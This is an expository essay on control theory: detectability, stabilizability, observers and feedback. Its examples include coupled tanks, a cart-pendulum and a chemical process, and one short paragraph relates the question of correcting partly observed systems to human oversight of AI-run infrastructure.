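# Detectability and stabilizability: correcting a system without observing all of its states

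## States, modes and feedback

Control theory is the mathematical study of how to keep a system behaving as intended by measuring it and acting on it. It developed around engines, aircraft and chemical plants, and one of its basic questions is whether correcting a system requires observing all of it. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, what kind of information, and how much of it, a desired type of control requires. Engineers now know that a linear system can be corrected if and only if every pattern of motion that does not die out by itself shows in the measurements (detectability) and responds to the controls (stabilizability). The other patterns do not need to be observed.

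If AI systems come to make most of the routine decisions in power, water, logistics or markets, nobody could follow each decision, and the same question arises of whether people could correct a system they see only in part. That question is part of the worry about gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the systems people depend on.

### Two connected tanks

Kalman's vocabulary is still standard. The plant is the thing to be controlled, such as a car, an aeroplane or a chemical reactor. Its inputs are the quantities a controller can change, like the position of the accelerator, and its outputs are the quantities a controller can measure directly, like the speedometer reading. The state is the smallest set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how the plant will behave, whatever its earlier history.

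Take two equal water tanks with a narrow pipe between them. The state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the heights of the water in centimetres above or below the level the operator wants. Water runs through the pipe from the fuller tank to the emptier one, and for each centimetre of difference one level falls and the other rises by 1 centimetre per hour. A pump on the first tank changes its level by u centimetres per hour. With a prime for "rate of change", the equations are:

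x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂ + u

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

Engineers write any linear plant, of whatever size, in the same compact form:

x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here x is the list of states, u the input and y the output. The matrix A gives the effect of each state on every state's rate of change, B shows where the input enters, and C gives the combination of states that the gauges measure. For the tanks, A = [−1 1; 1 −1] and B = [1; 0], where a semicolon starts a new row. If the only gauge is in the first tank, C = [1 0].

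These equations, called the plant model, simplify the real system. In a University of Toronto exercise on two connected tanks, the flow is proportional to the square root of the difference in level, which no matrix can reproduce exactly. The linear version suits slow flow through a long, thin pipe.

When the pump is off, the right-hand sides of the two equations add to zero, so the total x₁ + x₂ never changes. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ shrinks at a rate of twice its own size per hour. Although the two levels affect each other, their total and difference evolve independently.

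Every linear plant whose eigenvalues all differ has such patterns. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Properties of LTI State-Space Models* (LTI means linear and time-invariant), find them by looking for motions in which all the states scale as e^(λt) and so stay in fixed proportion to one another. Putting such a motion into x′ = Ax gives Av = λv. The number λ is an eigenvalue of A, the vector v lists the proportions, and the pair is a mode. A plant with n states and n distinct eigenvalues has n modes, and its motion without input is always a sum of these modes, each evolving independently at its own rate. In the tanks, the proportions (1, 1) go with the eigenvalue 0, and (1, −1) with −2.

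A mode grows if its eigenvalue λ is positive and decays if λ is negative, doubling or halving in a time of ln 2/|λ|, or about 0.69/|λ|. At a rate of −2 per hour, a difference in level halves every 21 minutes. If the first tank starts 10 centimetres too high and the second at the right level, the two agree to within a tenth of a millimetre after three and a half hours. Some plants have complex eigenvalues. Their modes oscillate as they grow or decay, and the real part of λ determines whether they grow or decay and how fast.

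The eigenvalue 0 is the border case. Those 10 surplus centimetres spread evenly, 5 to each tank, and stay there. Even an unnoticed inflow of 0.1 centimetres per hour into the first tank adds 2.4 centimetres to the total every day without limit, whereas it shifts the difference by only 0.05 centimetres in all. Oppenheim and Verghese therefore count a plant as asymptotically stable only if every eigenvalue has a real part strictly below zero. A mode at exactly zero belongs with the unstable ones because it does not die out by itself.

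The plant becomes unstable if each tank has a faulty inlet valve that lets in an extra 0.1 centimetres per hour for every centimetre the level is too high, and the pipe is widened slightly to carry 1.05 times as much. The matrix becomes A = [−0.95 1.05; 1.05 −0.95]. The difference still decays at −2, but the total now grows at +0.1 per hour, doubling about every seven hours. An error of 1 centimetre in the total becomes 11 centimetres after a day and more than a metre after two.

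### Feedback

An operator could try to deal with the faulty valves by calculating how much to pump and then pumping that amount. This is open-loop control, which relies on what the controller knew at the start. Suppose the operator believes the total is 10 centimetres too high when it is really 11, and quickly pumps out 10. The remaining centimetre starts doubling again. Open-loop control does nothing to correct errors, even ones that somebody has noticed, as Oppenheim and Verghese point out in a companion chapter, *State Observers and State Feedback* (2010).

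Feedback means measuring the plant while it runs and computing the input from the measurements. If the pump removes 1.1 centimetres per hour from the first tank for each centimetre of surplus in the total, then u = −1.1(x₁ + x₂). The total now changes at 0.1 − 1.1 = −1 times its size per hour, so the surplus halves every 42 minutes instead of doubling every seven hours. The other eigenvalue stays at −2. A misjudged starting level no longer matters much, because the pump keeps responding to the remaining surplus.

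That rule uses both levels. If only the first tank has a gauge, the controller has to work from that level alone, which Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese call the output feedback problem in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. The raw reading is enough to stabilize the tanks, for example by setting u = −1.1x₁, though the slower mode now takes more than two hours to halve. Some other plants need more than the raw reading. If a controller pushes a frictionless cart back towards its mark in proportion to its distance from the mark, the cart swings back and forth forever, because the right push also depends on the cart's speed, which the position gauge doesn't measure. But the controller can calculate the speed from successive positions. As a general remedy, Dahleh and colleagues describe an observer, a calculation that runs alongside the plant and estimates the missing states from the inputs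 and outputs. The feedback rule then uses the estimates as if they were measurements.

### Observability and controllability

An observer can recover only what the outputs contain. Kalman called a plant completely observable if its outputs over some finite time are enough to determine every state variable. With no input, the output is Cx, its first derivative is CAx, its second is CA²x, and so on. Each gives another equation for the n unknown states. Derivatives beyond the (n − 1)th add nothing new, so the plant is observable exactly when the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that n of the equations are independent.

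For the tanks with the faulty valves, n is 2 and the result depends on the gauge:

| Gauge reads | C | CA | Rank | Mode missing from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in the first tank | [1 0] | [−0.95 1.05] | 2 | None |
| Total of both levels | [1 1] | [0.1 0.1] | 1 | Difference, which decays at −2 |
| Difference between levels | [1 −1] | [−2 2] | 1 | Total, which grows at +0.1 |

The plant fails the test by the same margin with either of the last two gauges, but the practical consequences are very different. An operator who sees only the total misses a difference between the tanks that will disappear within hours, whereas one who sees only the difference reads a steady zero while both tanks overflow together.

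*State Observers and State Feedback* gives the example of a ship whose two states, heading error and rate of turn, are sampled at regular intervals. In a sampled plant, each mode is multiplied by its eigenvalue at every step, so the border between growth and decay is at 1 instead of 0. If an instrument measures only the rate of turn, a mode with eigenvalue exactly 1 does not affect the reading. The navigator can then know the ship's rate of turn precisely but not its heading, and waiting does not help because an error in the estimated heading never decays.

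Controllability is the counterpart of observability for inputs. Kalman defined a plant as completely controllable if, for every starting state, some input brings it to zero in finite time. This holds exactly when the matrix with columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank n. Kalman showed that transposing the matrices and swapping inputs and outputs turns the test for either property into the test for the other. The pump on the first tank makes the plant controllable, since B = [1; 0] and AB = [−0.95; 1.05] point in different directions. A pump that feeds both tanks equally does not, since B = [1; 1] and AB = [0.1; 0.1] point in the same direction. That pump cannot affect the difference between the levels.

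Symmetry of this kind often makes a system uncontrollable. Chen, in *Controllability and Observability*, gives the example of two identical masses on identical springs with one force acting on both. If the masses start from rest, they move identically whatever the force. Kalman's example has two identical units in parallel, each decaying at a rate of −1. However a single input is split between them, it cannot control one combination of their states. Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, remarks that such plants are not uncommon in practice. Describing a plant with more variables than it needs is enough to produce one.

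Such failures are also hard to discover by experiment. MIT OpenCourseWare's *State-Space Systems* (2010) compares two plants with two states each, one with a state that never affects the output and one with a state that the input never affects. From rest, both respond to inputs exactly as a plant with a single state would. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that any linear plant divides into four parts, according to whether the input affects them and whether they affect the output, and that the response of a plant at rest to test inputs identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. Knowing that the other parts are harmless therefore requires other information, such as the plant's design.

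Full observability and controllability are sufficient for stabilization, but not necessary. *Feedback Stabilization* (Frazzoli, 2011) states that a controller that can measure every state can use feedback to place the eigenvalues anywhere, with complex ones in conjugate pairs, if and only if the plant is controllable. Stability requires only that every eigenvalue have a negative real part. In the tank example, the difference between the two tanks has an eigenvalue of −2 even without control, so it decays on its own. A gauge that reads only the total and a pump that feeds both tanks equally fail the observability and controllability rank tests, but the operator can still use them to stop the overflow. The rank tests don't account for which modes would settle without control.

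### What "correcting" can mean

In ordinary speech, "correcting a system" can refer to at least three aims. The most modest is to make errors shrink instead of grow, so that the variables that matter return to a safe range and stay there. The theorem on detectability and stabilizability covers only this aim.

A more ambitious aim is to steer the plant to a chosen state. Gilbert (1963) quotes an early definition by Kalman of controllability as the ability to move from any initial state to "any desired state" in finite time. Being able to reach a state does not guarantee being able to stay there. With the pump on the first tank, an operator can bring the first level to zero and the second to 3 centimetres at the same moment, but the second level will immediately start falling at nearly 3 centimetres per hour, and the pump cannot hold both levels in place. Lund University's *Linear Systems*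 (2019) lists the ability to hold any state, or to follow any path, among the definitions of controllability that the field did not adopt. The results on steering also assume an unrestricted input and an accurate plant model, and these assumptions seldom hold fully. Dahleh and colleagues point to them as one reason for treating stabilization as a separate problem.

The last aim is to choose the target, which the mathematics does not determine. Kalman assumed that the desired state is zero at all times. This is convenient because levels can be measured from any reference point, but somebody still has to choose that point. If the operator marks the zero on the tank gauges 20 centimetres too high, the eigenvalues and the results of both rank tests stay the same, and the feedback still holds the water steady, but at the wrong level.

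## The two conditions and the proof that they suffice

For the least demanding of these aims, making errors shrink, control theorists use two conditions weaker than Kalman's rank tests. A plant is detectable if every unstable mode affects the output, and stabilizable if the input can affect every unstable mode.

The tanks with the faulty valves meet both conditions even if the gauge reads only the total and the pump feeds both tanks equally. They are not detectable if the gauge reads only the difference.

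A controller that receives only the output and sets only the input can stabilize a linear plant if and only if the plant is both detectable and stabilizable. The proof that these conditions are necessary takes a few lines and applies to every such controller. The proof that they are sufficient shows how to build a controller that stabilizes the plant.

### Three ways to state each condition

Each condition has three common definitions, which are equivalent. In the table, a matrix is stable if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Re λ is the real part of λ, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

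| | Detectable | Stabilizable |
|---|---|---|
| By modes | If Av = λv with v ≠ 0 and Re λ ≥ 0, then Cv ≠ 0 | If wA = λw with w ≠ 0 and Re λ ≥ 0, then wB ≠ 0 |
| By gain | Some matrix L makes A − LC stable | Some matrix K makes A − BK stable |
| By rank | [A − λI; C] has rank n whenever Re λ ≥ 0 | [A − λI  B] has rank n whenever Re λ ≥ 0 |

The row vector w is the counterpart of v for inputs. Its entries weight the states so that, when the input is off, the change in the weighted sum wx depends only on wx. In the faulty tanks, w = [1 1] has the eigenvalue +0.1, and wx is the total. The pump on the first tank can change the total because wB = 1.

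The definition by rank is the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus (PBH) test, which Vasile Popov, Vitold Belevitch and Malo Hautus developed between 1966 and 1969. It restates the definition by modes. A matrix with n columns has rank below n exactly when it turns some nonzero vector v into zero. For the stacked matrix, this means that (A − λI)v = 0 and Cv = 0, so v is a mode that does not show up in the measurements. At any λ that is not an eigenvalue, A − λI already has rank n, so the engineer needs to check only the unstable eigenvalues. For the tanks with a gauge on the difference, the stack at λ = 0.1 is [−1.05 1.05; 1.05 −1.05; 1 −1]. Its rows are multiples of one another, so the rank is 1 instead of 2 and the plant fails the test. With a gauge on the total, the last row becomes [1 1] and the rank is 2.

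Checking modes one at a time can give the wrong answer when two of them share an eigenvalue. Suppose x₁′ = x₁ and x₂′ = x₂, and a gauge reads x₁ + x₂. Either state alone would show in the reading, but if the plant starts at (1, −1), the reading stays at zero while both states grow. This plant fails the PBH test because A − I is all zeros, so the stack has rank 1 instead of the required 2. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, defined both properties mode by mode, but only for plants with distinct eigenvalues.

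The definition by gain is the one that engineers build from. If v is a hidden mode, then LCv = 0, and so (A − LC)v = λv whatever L is. A hidden unstable mode therefore rules out a stabilizing L. To see the converse, separate the state into a part that shows in the output and a hidden part, as Ratliff (2022), in *Stabilizability & Detectability*, does. With the subscript s for the part that shows and h for the hidden part, the matrices become:

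A = [Aₛ 0; A₂₁ Aₕ], C = [Cₛ 0]

The top-right block of A is zero because a hidden part that influenced the visible part would affect the output. The visible part is observable, so the designer can choose the eigenvalues of Aₛ − LₛCₛ through Lₛ, just as feedback allows in a controllable plant. With L = [Lₛ; 0], the eigenvalues of A − LC are the chosen ones and those of Aₕ. In a detectable plant, the eigenvalues of Aₕ already have negative real parts, so A − LC is stable. Transposing the matrices gives the corresponding argument for stabilizability.

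The freedom to choose eigenvalues is itself a theorem, and it was harder to prove for plants with several inputs. Wonham (1967), in *On Pole Assignment in Multi-Input Controllable Linear Systems*, started from the single-input case, which engineers already understood. In that case, there are coordinates in which the last row of A holds the coefficients of the polynomial whose roots are the eigenvalues, and the input enters only that row. The designer can use feedback to add any number to each coefficient, and so can put the roots anywhere. For several inputs, Wonham first used one feedback loop to make all the eigenvalues distinct. Some fixed mixture of the inputs then controls the whole plant by itself, and a second loop can treat that mixture as a single input. Wonham thought the proof "excessively clumsy beside the simplicity of the result".

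One can also find K without placing eigenvalues one by one. Ratliff looks for a symmetric matrix P, with only positive eigenvalues, that makes AP + PAᵀ − BBᵀ negative definite (all its eigenvalues below zero). Such a P exists exactly when the plant is stabilizable, and K = ½BᵀP⁻¹ then stabilizes it. For the one-state plant x′ = x + u, the requirement is 2P − 1 < 0, so P can be any number between 0 and ½, and K = 1/(2P) can be any number above 1. These are exactly the gains that stabilize the plant, since u = −Kx gives x′ = (1 − K)x.

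### Who introduced the conditions and their names

The idea predates the terms "detectability" and "stabilizability." In 1963, while studying compensators, the controllers added to a plant to change its response, Gilbert remarked that it is often sufficient for the unstable modes to be controllable and observable. This leaves the designer with fewer constraints, but Gilbert did not develop the remark into a general theorem.

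Wonham's February 1967 report on eigenvalue placement contains neither "stabilizable" nor "detectable". Wonham's December 1967 journal article of the same title adds that linear state feedback can stabilize a plant if and only if the unstable modes are controllable. It also shows that a Luenberger observer exists if and only if the dual condition on the outputs holds. *A Review of the Matrix Riccati Equation* (Kučera, 1973) credits both terms to the December article, and the eigenvalue form of their definitions to both that article and a 1970 paper by Hautus.

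Those results treat feedback and estimation separately. *On the existence of stabilizing compensation* (Potter and Vander Velde, 1969) combines them, proving that a compensator using the available measurements can stabilize the plant if and only if the unstable modes are observable from those measurements and controllable through the control input.

In a 1968 article, Wonham had meanwhile applied the same two conditions to optimal control, where C has a different meaning. An optimal controller minimizes the total penalty over time on Cx and on the effort u. C therefore specifies the quantities the designer wants to keep small, whether or not anyone measures them. The designer finds the feedback rule by solving the Riccati matrix equation, which may have several solutions. Kučera shows that it has exactly one nonnegative solution, and that this solution stabilizes the plant, if and only if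 the plant is stabilizable and, with this C, detectable.

An optimal controller can leave an unstable mode uncorrected if its objective omits that mode, even when the sensors measure the mode well. For example, take x′ = x + u with a penalty on control effort alone. The Riccati equation is 2P − P² = 0 and the feedback rule is u = −Px. The solution P = 2 gives x′ = −x, which is stable. The solution P = 0 applies no control, which is optimal because it incurs no penalty, but x grows without limit. Adding any penalty on x, however small, rules out P = 0.

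### Why no controller can do without them

Suppose an unstable mode does not appear in the output, so that Av = λv and Cv = 0. Let the plant start from 0 in one run and from v in another. Under equal inputs, linearity makes the states differ by e^(λt)v and the outputs by e^(λt)Cv, which is zero. A controller with the same initial state in both runs therefore receives the same readings and sends the same inputs. The difference between the plant states grows, or stays constant if λ = 0, so they cannot both converge to zero. If λ is complex, the difference is instead the real part of e^(λt)v, which oscillates without dying out.

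This argument holds even if the controller is nonlinear, remembers every reading, and has unlimited computing power. It also covers a controller that makes random choices, because we can give both runs the same random numbers. It does assume that the controller learns about the starting state only from its readings. A controller that knew the state exactly could calculate the right push for a mode it can affect, but any error in that knowledge would grow, as it did for the operator who misjudged the surplus in the tanks.

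For an unstable mode that the input cannot move, take the row vector w with wA = λw and wB = 0, and follow the single number q = wx. Its rate of change is

q′ = wAx + wBu = λq

so q(t) = e^(λt)q(0), whatever the input. Unless q happens to start at zero, it never dies out. More gauges make no difference here. An operator who measured every state could watch q grow and know exactly how fast, without being able to slow it down.

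### Building the controller

The construction starts with an observer that simulates the plant and corrects itself whenever its predicted output differs from the real one. Writing x̂ for its estimate of the state, the equation is:

x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

The matrix L sets how strongly each state estimate responds to the difference between the actual and predicted readings. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Subtracting the observer's equation from x′ = Ax + Bu gives e′ = (A − LC)e. The input u cancels, so the error evolves the same way whatever the controller does. Detectability guarantees that some L makes A − LC stable, and with that L the error decays to zero from any starting value.

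The controller then applies u = −Kx̂. Since x̂ = x − e, the plant and the error together obey:

x′ = (A − BK)x + BKe

e′ = (A − LC)e

In matrix form, the equations for x and e have the matrix [A − BK  BK; 0  A − LC]. The block of zeros means that the error evolves independently of the state. It also makes the matrix block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of the two diagonal blocks. Because the system is stabilizable, some K makes A − BK stable. Every eigenvalue then has a negative real part and the whole system is stable, which completes the proof.

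The construction also lets an engineer choose K as if every state had a gauge and L as if nobody were controlling the plant, and the combination will be stable. Control theorists call this the separation principle. It holds in a stronger sense for plants with random disturbances and noisy gauges. Dahleh and colleagues describe the case of Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, where one can find the best L while ignoring the control objective and the best K while ignoring the noise. The observer with the best L is the Kalman filter.

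The separation generally fails in nonlinear plants. An inaccurate plant model disturbs it even in linear ones, because small numbers appear in the block of zeros. Dahleh and colleagues point out that the closed-loop system remains stable if the errors in A, B and C are small enough, since eigenvalues change continuously with the entries of a matrix. They consider an error in the number of states much worse, and regard some uncertainty about that number as unavoidable.

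The worked example is a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. The plant has four states: the cart's position and speed, and the pendulum's angle and turning speed. The only gauge measures the cart's position. The design places all four eigenvalues of the error dynamics at −4. In the simulation, the pendulum starts 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from upright, while the observer's initial estimate is that it is exactly upright. The estimates converge to the true states, but two entries of the observer gain L run into the thousands, and large gains amplify noise from the gauge.

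### A plant with a state that nobody measures

Consider a plant with three states, an input that acts on the first and a gauge that reads the second:

x₁′ = x₁ + u

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

x₃′ = x₁ − 2x₃

y = x₂

The plant's eigenvalues are 1, −1 and −2. Without input, x₁ doubles every 0.69 time units, and x₂ and x₃ grow with it. The unstable mode has the proportions (1, ½, ⅓), so it appears in the gauge reading. The mode with eigenvalue −2 has the proportions (0, 0, 1) and does not affect the reading, because neither x₁ nor x₂ depends on x₃. The plant is therefore unobservable, but it is detectable because this hidden mode decays. It is also stabilizable, since the input acts directly on x₁.

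An observer for the first two states is enough. With gains of 12 and 5, its equations are:

x̂₁′ = x̂₁ + u + 12(y − x̂₂)

x̂₂′ = x̂₁ − x̂₂ + 5(y − x̂₂)

The errors obey e₁′ = e₁ − 12e₂ and e₂′ = e₁ − 6e₂. The eigenvalues of this system are the roots of λ² + 5λ + 6 = 0, which are −2 and −3. Setting u = −3x̂₁ turns the first equation of the plant into x₁′ = −2x₁ + 3e₁. The combined plant and observer has eigenvalues −2, −1 and −2 for the states and −2 and −3 for the errors, so all the states and errors decay to zero. x₃ decays with x₁, although the controller neither measures nor estimates it.

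The controller needs only x₁, and engineers often need only part of a state. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) studies versions of the PBH test for estimating or controlling chosen parts of the state. Earlier proofs of these tests covered only plants with a full set of independent eigenvectors.

Changing one number, so that the last equation reads x₃′ = x₁ + 0.1x₃, makes the hidden mode grow instead of decay, doubling about every 7 time units. The first two equations and the output are unchanged. The table shows both plants under the same controller, starting from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 5, with the observer's estimates starting at zero.

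| Time | x₁ | Gauge reading y | x₃ in the original plant | x₃ in the altered plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.18 | 6.76 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 9.16 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 137 |

In between, x₁ rises to about 1.28 before it falls, because the observer's estimate of x₁ starts at zero and takes time to correct. If x₁ were measured directly, the rule u = −3x₁ would make it fall from the start. The separation principle guarantees that the errors die out eventually, but they can push the state further from zero first.

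By time 10 the operator of either plant sees a reading of zero. No other controller that works from y alone could stabilize the altered plant. If x₃ had started at 6 instead of 5, every reading and every input would have been the same, but the difference in x₃ would have grown from 1 to 20 by time 30. Under the controller in the table, x₃ settles only if it starts at about −1.81. Kalman's result on plants at rest implies that test inputs would not reveal the danger either.

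The altered plant is still stabilizable, because the input can act on x₃ through x₁. Moving the gauge from x₂ to x₃ would also make the plant detectable. Both growing modes would then show in the reading, and the hidden state would be x₂, which decays at −1 once x₁ has settled. Both arrangements use one gauge, so detectability here depends on which modes the gauge shows.

### Why the controller needs memory

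An observer has its own state, which it keeps over time. The controller for the tanks did not need an observer, because u = −1.1x₁ was enough, but a controller cannot always do without one. Consider the frictionless cart, whose equation is x″ = u, where x″ is the acceleration, with a gauge that reads the position y = x. No constant k in the rule u = −ky stabilizes the cart, because the eigenvalues solve λ² + k = 0. If k is positive, they are ±i√k, where i is the square root of −1, and the cart oscillates forever. If k is negative, one eigenvalue is positive and the cart runs away. If k is zero, the cart drifts.

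Using some other continuous function of the current position for the push, u = −f(x), does not help. The cart then behaves like a ball rolling without friction in a valley whose shape depends on f, so its total energy, kinetic plus potential, never changes. If it starts with more energy than it would have at rest at the bottom, it cannot come to rest there. To remove energy, the controller must push against the motion, but a single position reading does not show which way the cart is moving.

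The controller can fix this by storing just one number, z. It estimates the speed as s = z + 4y and updates z by the rule z′ = u − 4s. The error of the speed estimate then decays as e^(−4t). With u = −2y − 3s, the cart settles with eigenvalues −1 and −2. This estimator is a reduced-order observer, which estimates only what the gauges don't already supply. Dahleh and colleagues note that for n states and p independent readings, it needs to track only n − p numbers. With noisy gauges, they prefer the full version because it filters the readings.

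The three-state plant also needs a controller with memory. Under u = −ky, the eigenvalues of its first two states solve λ² = 1 − k, so depending on k, these states either oscillate forever or contain a mode that does not decay. Lunze (1984), in *A Procedure for Designing Stabilizing Output Feedback Controllers*, analyses a similar case, in which the unstable state is measured directly but the input reaches it only through a second state that decays. A constant gain can stabilize that plant only if the second state decays faster than the unstable one grows. If the rates are −1 and 2, for instance, the eigenvalues add up to 1 whatever the gain, so at least one has a positive real part. A controller with an observer can stabilize the plant even then, because the plant is both detectable and stabilizable.

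The theorem therefore guarantees that a stabilizing controller exists, but the controller may be more complex than a fixed multiple of the latest reading. When Lunze wrote, there was no equally simple test for whether a fixed multiple would suffice. Each known condition was only necessary, only sufficient, or limited to special classes of plants.

### What "detectable" does not mean

If a plant is observable, the designer can make an observer's errors die out as fast as desired, at least when the plant model is exact and there is no noise. If the plant is only detectable, errors in the hidden part die out at a rate fixed by the plant. For example, extending the observer of the three-state plant with x̂₃′ = x̂₁ − 2x̂₃ gives an estimate that converges to x₃. But once x̂₁ is right, the remaining error decays as e^(−2t) whatever the gain, because the readings carry no information about it. If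 the hidden mode decayed as e^(−0.001t) instead, the plant would still be detectable, but an error in x̂₃ would take almost 700 time units to halve.

The technical sense of "detectable" differs from the everyday one. Gilbert wrote in 1963, before the technical term existed, that unobservable coordinates are "not detectible" in the output. In that everyday sense, x₃ is undetectable even in the original plant, yet the plant itself is detectable in the technical sense. The technical term describes the plant and its gauges together, and it allows any number of unnoticed errors as long as they fade. A plant whose modes all decay is therefore detectable even with no gauges.

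A plant can reveal many errors and still not be detectable. The ship with an instrument for its rate of turn registers every swerve, but an error in the estimated heading never shows in the measurements and never fades, so the ship is not detectable. In the altered three-state plant, somebody would presumably notice eventually that x₃ had reached 137, because something would overflow or break. That observation would be a new measurement, not included in the matrix C. If it arrived continuously and early enough to act on, it would act as a gauge on x₃, and the plant with that gauge is detectable. A single alarm after the damage is done does not give the controller a signal it can use for feedback.

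## How much must be measured, and how strongly one must act

The theorem determines whether any controller can stabilize a plant, but not how hard the job is. A growing mode can pass the test for detectability even if it barely affects the gauge reading. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) prints a 1989 lecture on what unstable plants demand in practice. In an introduction to it, the control theorist Karl Åström recalls young colleagues who said, "I believed that controllability and observability were the only things that mattered."

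### Pole vectors

An unstable mode with proportions v shows in the output if Cv is not zero, and it shows more strongly when Cv is larger. Havre and Skogestad (2003), in *Selection of variables for stabilizing control using pole vectors*, scale v to length 1 and call Cv the output pole vector of the mode ("pole" is another word for an eigenvalue of the plant). Each entry measures how strongly the mode shows at one sensor. The input pole vector wB, with w also scaled to length 1, has one entry per actuator (a pump, valve or motor), which measures how strongly that actuator moves the mode.

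Havre and Skogestad use these entries to calculate the least input that stabilization takes. Every gauge has some noise, and a controller that responds to the gauge also responds to the noise, so the input never comes to rest. Suppose the plant has one unstable mode, with a real eigenvalue p, and the gauge has white noise (equal power at every frequency) of unit intensity. The smallest possible long-run average of u² is then

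8p³(wv)² / (b²c²)

where b is the entry of wB for the chosen actuator and c is the entry of Cv for the chosen sensor. The factor wv is the same for every choice.

The formula comes from designing the feedback and the observer separately. The feedback that uses the least input is u = −(2p/b)wx̂, and the best observer gain is L = (2p/c)v. If the mode appears only weakly in the measurement, c is small, and the observer must multiply the reading by a large number to estimate the mode's size. This multiplies the noise by the same number, and the feedback passes the amplified noise to the actuator.

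In the tanks with the faulty valves, a gauge that reads the difference between the levels does not register the growing total. If the gauge is slightly miscalibrated and reads 1.01x₁ − x₂, the total affects the reading and the plant becomes detectable. But c is a hundredth of its value for a gauge in the first tank, so with the same noise the average of u² is at least 10,000 times as large, and the pump swings are about 100 times as large.

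A similar bound holds for the worst case. For any controller, there is a frequency at which an oscillating gauge error drives input swings at least 2p|wv|/|bc| times its own size. With the pump and the gauge both in the first tank, an error of 1 centimetre can force swings of 0.4 centimetres per hour. With the miscalibrated gauge, the same error can force swings of 40 centimetres per hour. If the pump cannot deliver that much, it runs at its limit and stops responding to the readings, and the total grows as if there were no feedback.

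A controller that uses every sensor and actuator replaces |c| and |b| with the lengths of the whole pole vectors. If one entry dominates a vector, the others add little to its length, so the extra sensors or actuators help little. The entries can be compared only after the engineer has scaled each input by its largest permitted change and each output by its noise and expected disturbances.

### A chemical plant with six unstable poles

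Havre and Skogestad give the example of a reactor whose contents give off heat as they react. Two of its modes do not die out. One is the volume of liquid, with eigenvalue 0, and the other is a thermal runaway, with eigenvalue 3.5. Both can be detected from the temperature, which is the only measurement that shows the runaway. Both also respond to the outflow valve, which is the only input that affects the volume. One thermometer and one valve are therefore enough to stabilize both modes, which Havre and Skogestad confirmed by designing the controller.

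Downs and Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman process in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. It has 12 inputs and 41 candidate measurements, of which Havre and Skogestad considered 11. At the operating point they studied, it has six unstable poles: 0, 0.001, the pair 0.023 ± 0.156i and the pair 3.066 ± 5.079i.

Havre and Skogestad started with the fastest pair of poles. Its entry for the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water is 1.485, and no other measurement has an entry above 0.410. Among the inputs, the flow of cooling water has the largest entry, 2.020, about twice the next. A simple controller that adjusts this flow according to that temperature stabilized the fast pair. When they recomputed the poles, they found that the same loop had also stabilized the slower pair, whose entry for that sensor was only 0.055. Two loops that control liquid levels stabilized the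 poles at 0 and 0.001.

Three loops thus stabilize the whole process, but they do not ensure that it produces the right chemicals. In most industrial plants, a lower layer of control keeps the process stable. An upper layer, which requires its own measurements, controls the quantities the operators care about by setting the lower layer's targets.

The formula for least input holds only for a single unstable mode. With several, a pole vector shows how much input it takes to move one mode while the others stay where they are, which Havre and Skogestad call unrealistic and, for some plants, misleading. They recommend stabilizing the fastest mode first, recomputing the pole vectors for the partly stabilized plant, and repeating until no unstable mode is left.

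### How many bits the controller needs

Sensors and controllers often communicate over a digital channel, which limits how much the controller can learn at each step. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum for a sampled plant, in which each mode is multiplied by its eigenvalue λ at every step. Stabilization requires a rate R, in bits per step, such that

R > Σ log₂|λ|

where the sum covers only the unstable eigenvalues. For a plant with eigenvalues 2, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the bound is log₂2 + log₂1.5, or about 1.585 bits. A thousand further states that decay by themselves would add nothing to it.

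Suppose the controller knows only that the two unstable states lie in a certain rectangle. In one step the plant stretches the rectangle by a factor of 2 in one direction and 1.5 in the other, so its area triples. A message of R bits can identify which of 2ᴿ pieces contains the state, which at best divides the area by 2ᴿ. The input can shift the rectangle towards zero but cannot shrink it. The uncertainty therefore shrinks only if 2ᴿ is greater than 3. Uncertainty about the stable states shrinks without any messages.

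For a plant that runs continuously, the theorem requires slightly more than one bit per doubling time of each unstable mode. The total in the faulty tanks doubles about every seven hours, so one bit every six hours is enough. Somebody who can see both tanks can supply that bit by reporting whether the total is too high or too low.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) explains how one bit per step can be enough. Suppose a system has one state, which is multiplied by a at each step, with a between 1 and 2, and then disturbed by noise of size at most B. If the controller knows that the state lies between −C and C, and a one-bit message gives the state's sign, the controller can push the state back by aC/2. The next state then has size at most aC/2 + B. Repeating this brings the bound down towards B/(1 − a/2). With B = 1, this limit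 is 4 for a = 1.5 and 20 for a = 1.9. A rate just above the minimum therefore keeps the state bounded, but the bound may be too loose to be useful.

Kawan and Delvenne (2014), in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, credit Delchamps with the pioneering work on such limits. According to Kawan and Yüksel (2019), *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, Wong and Brockett and, separately, Baillieul proved the earliest versions of the theorem. Tatikonda and Mitter, and Hespanha and colleagues, proved more general ones. All of these versions were for plants without noise. Sahai and Mitter extended the theorem to noisy plants, as did Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*.

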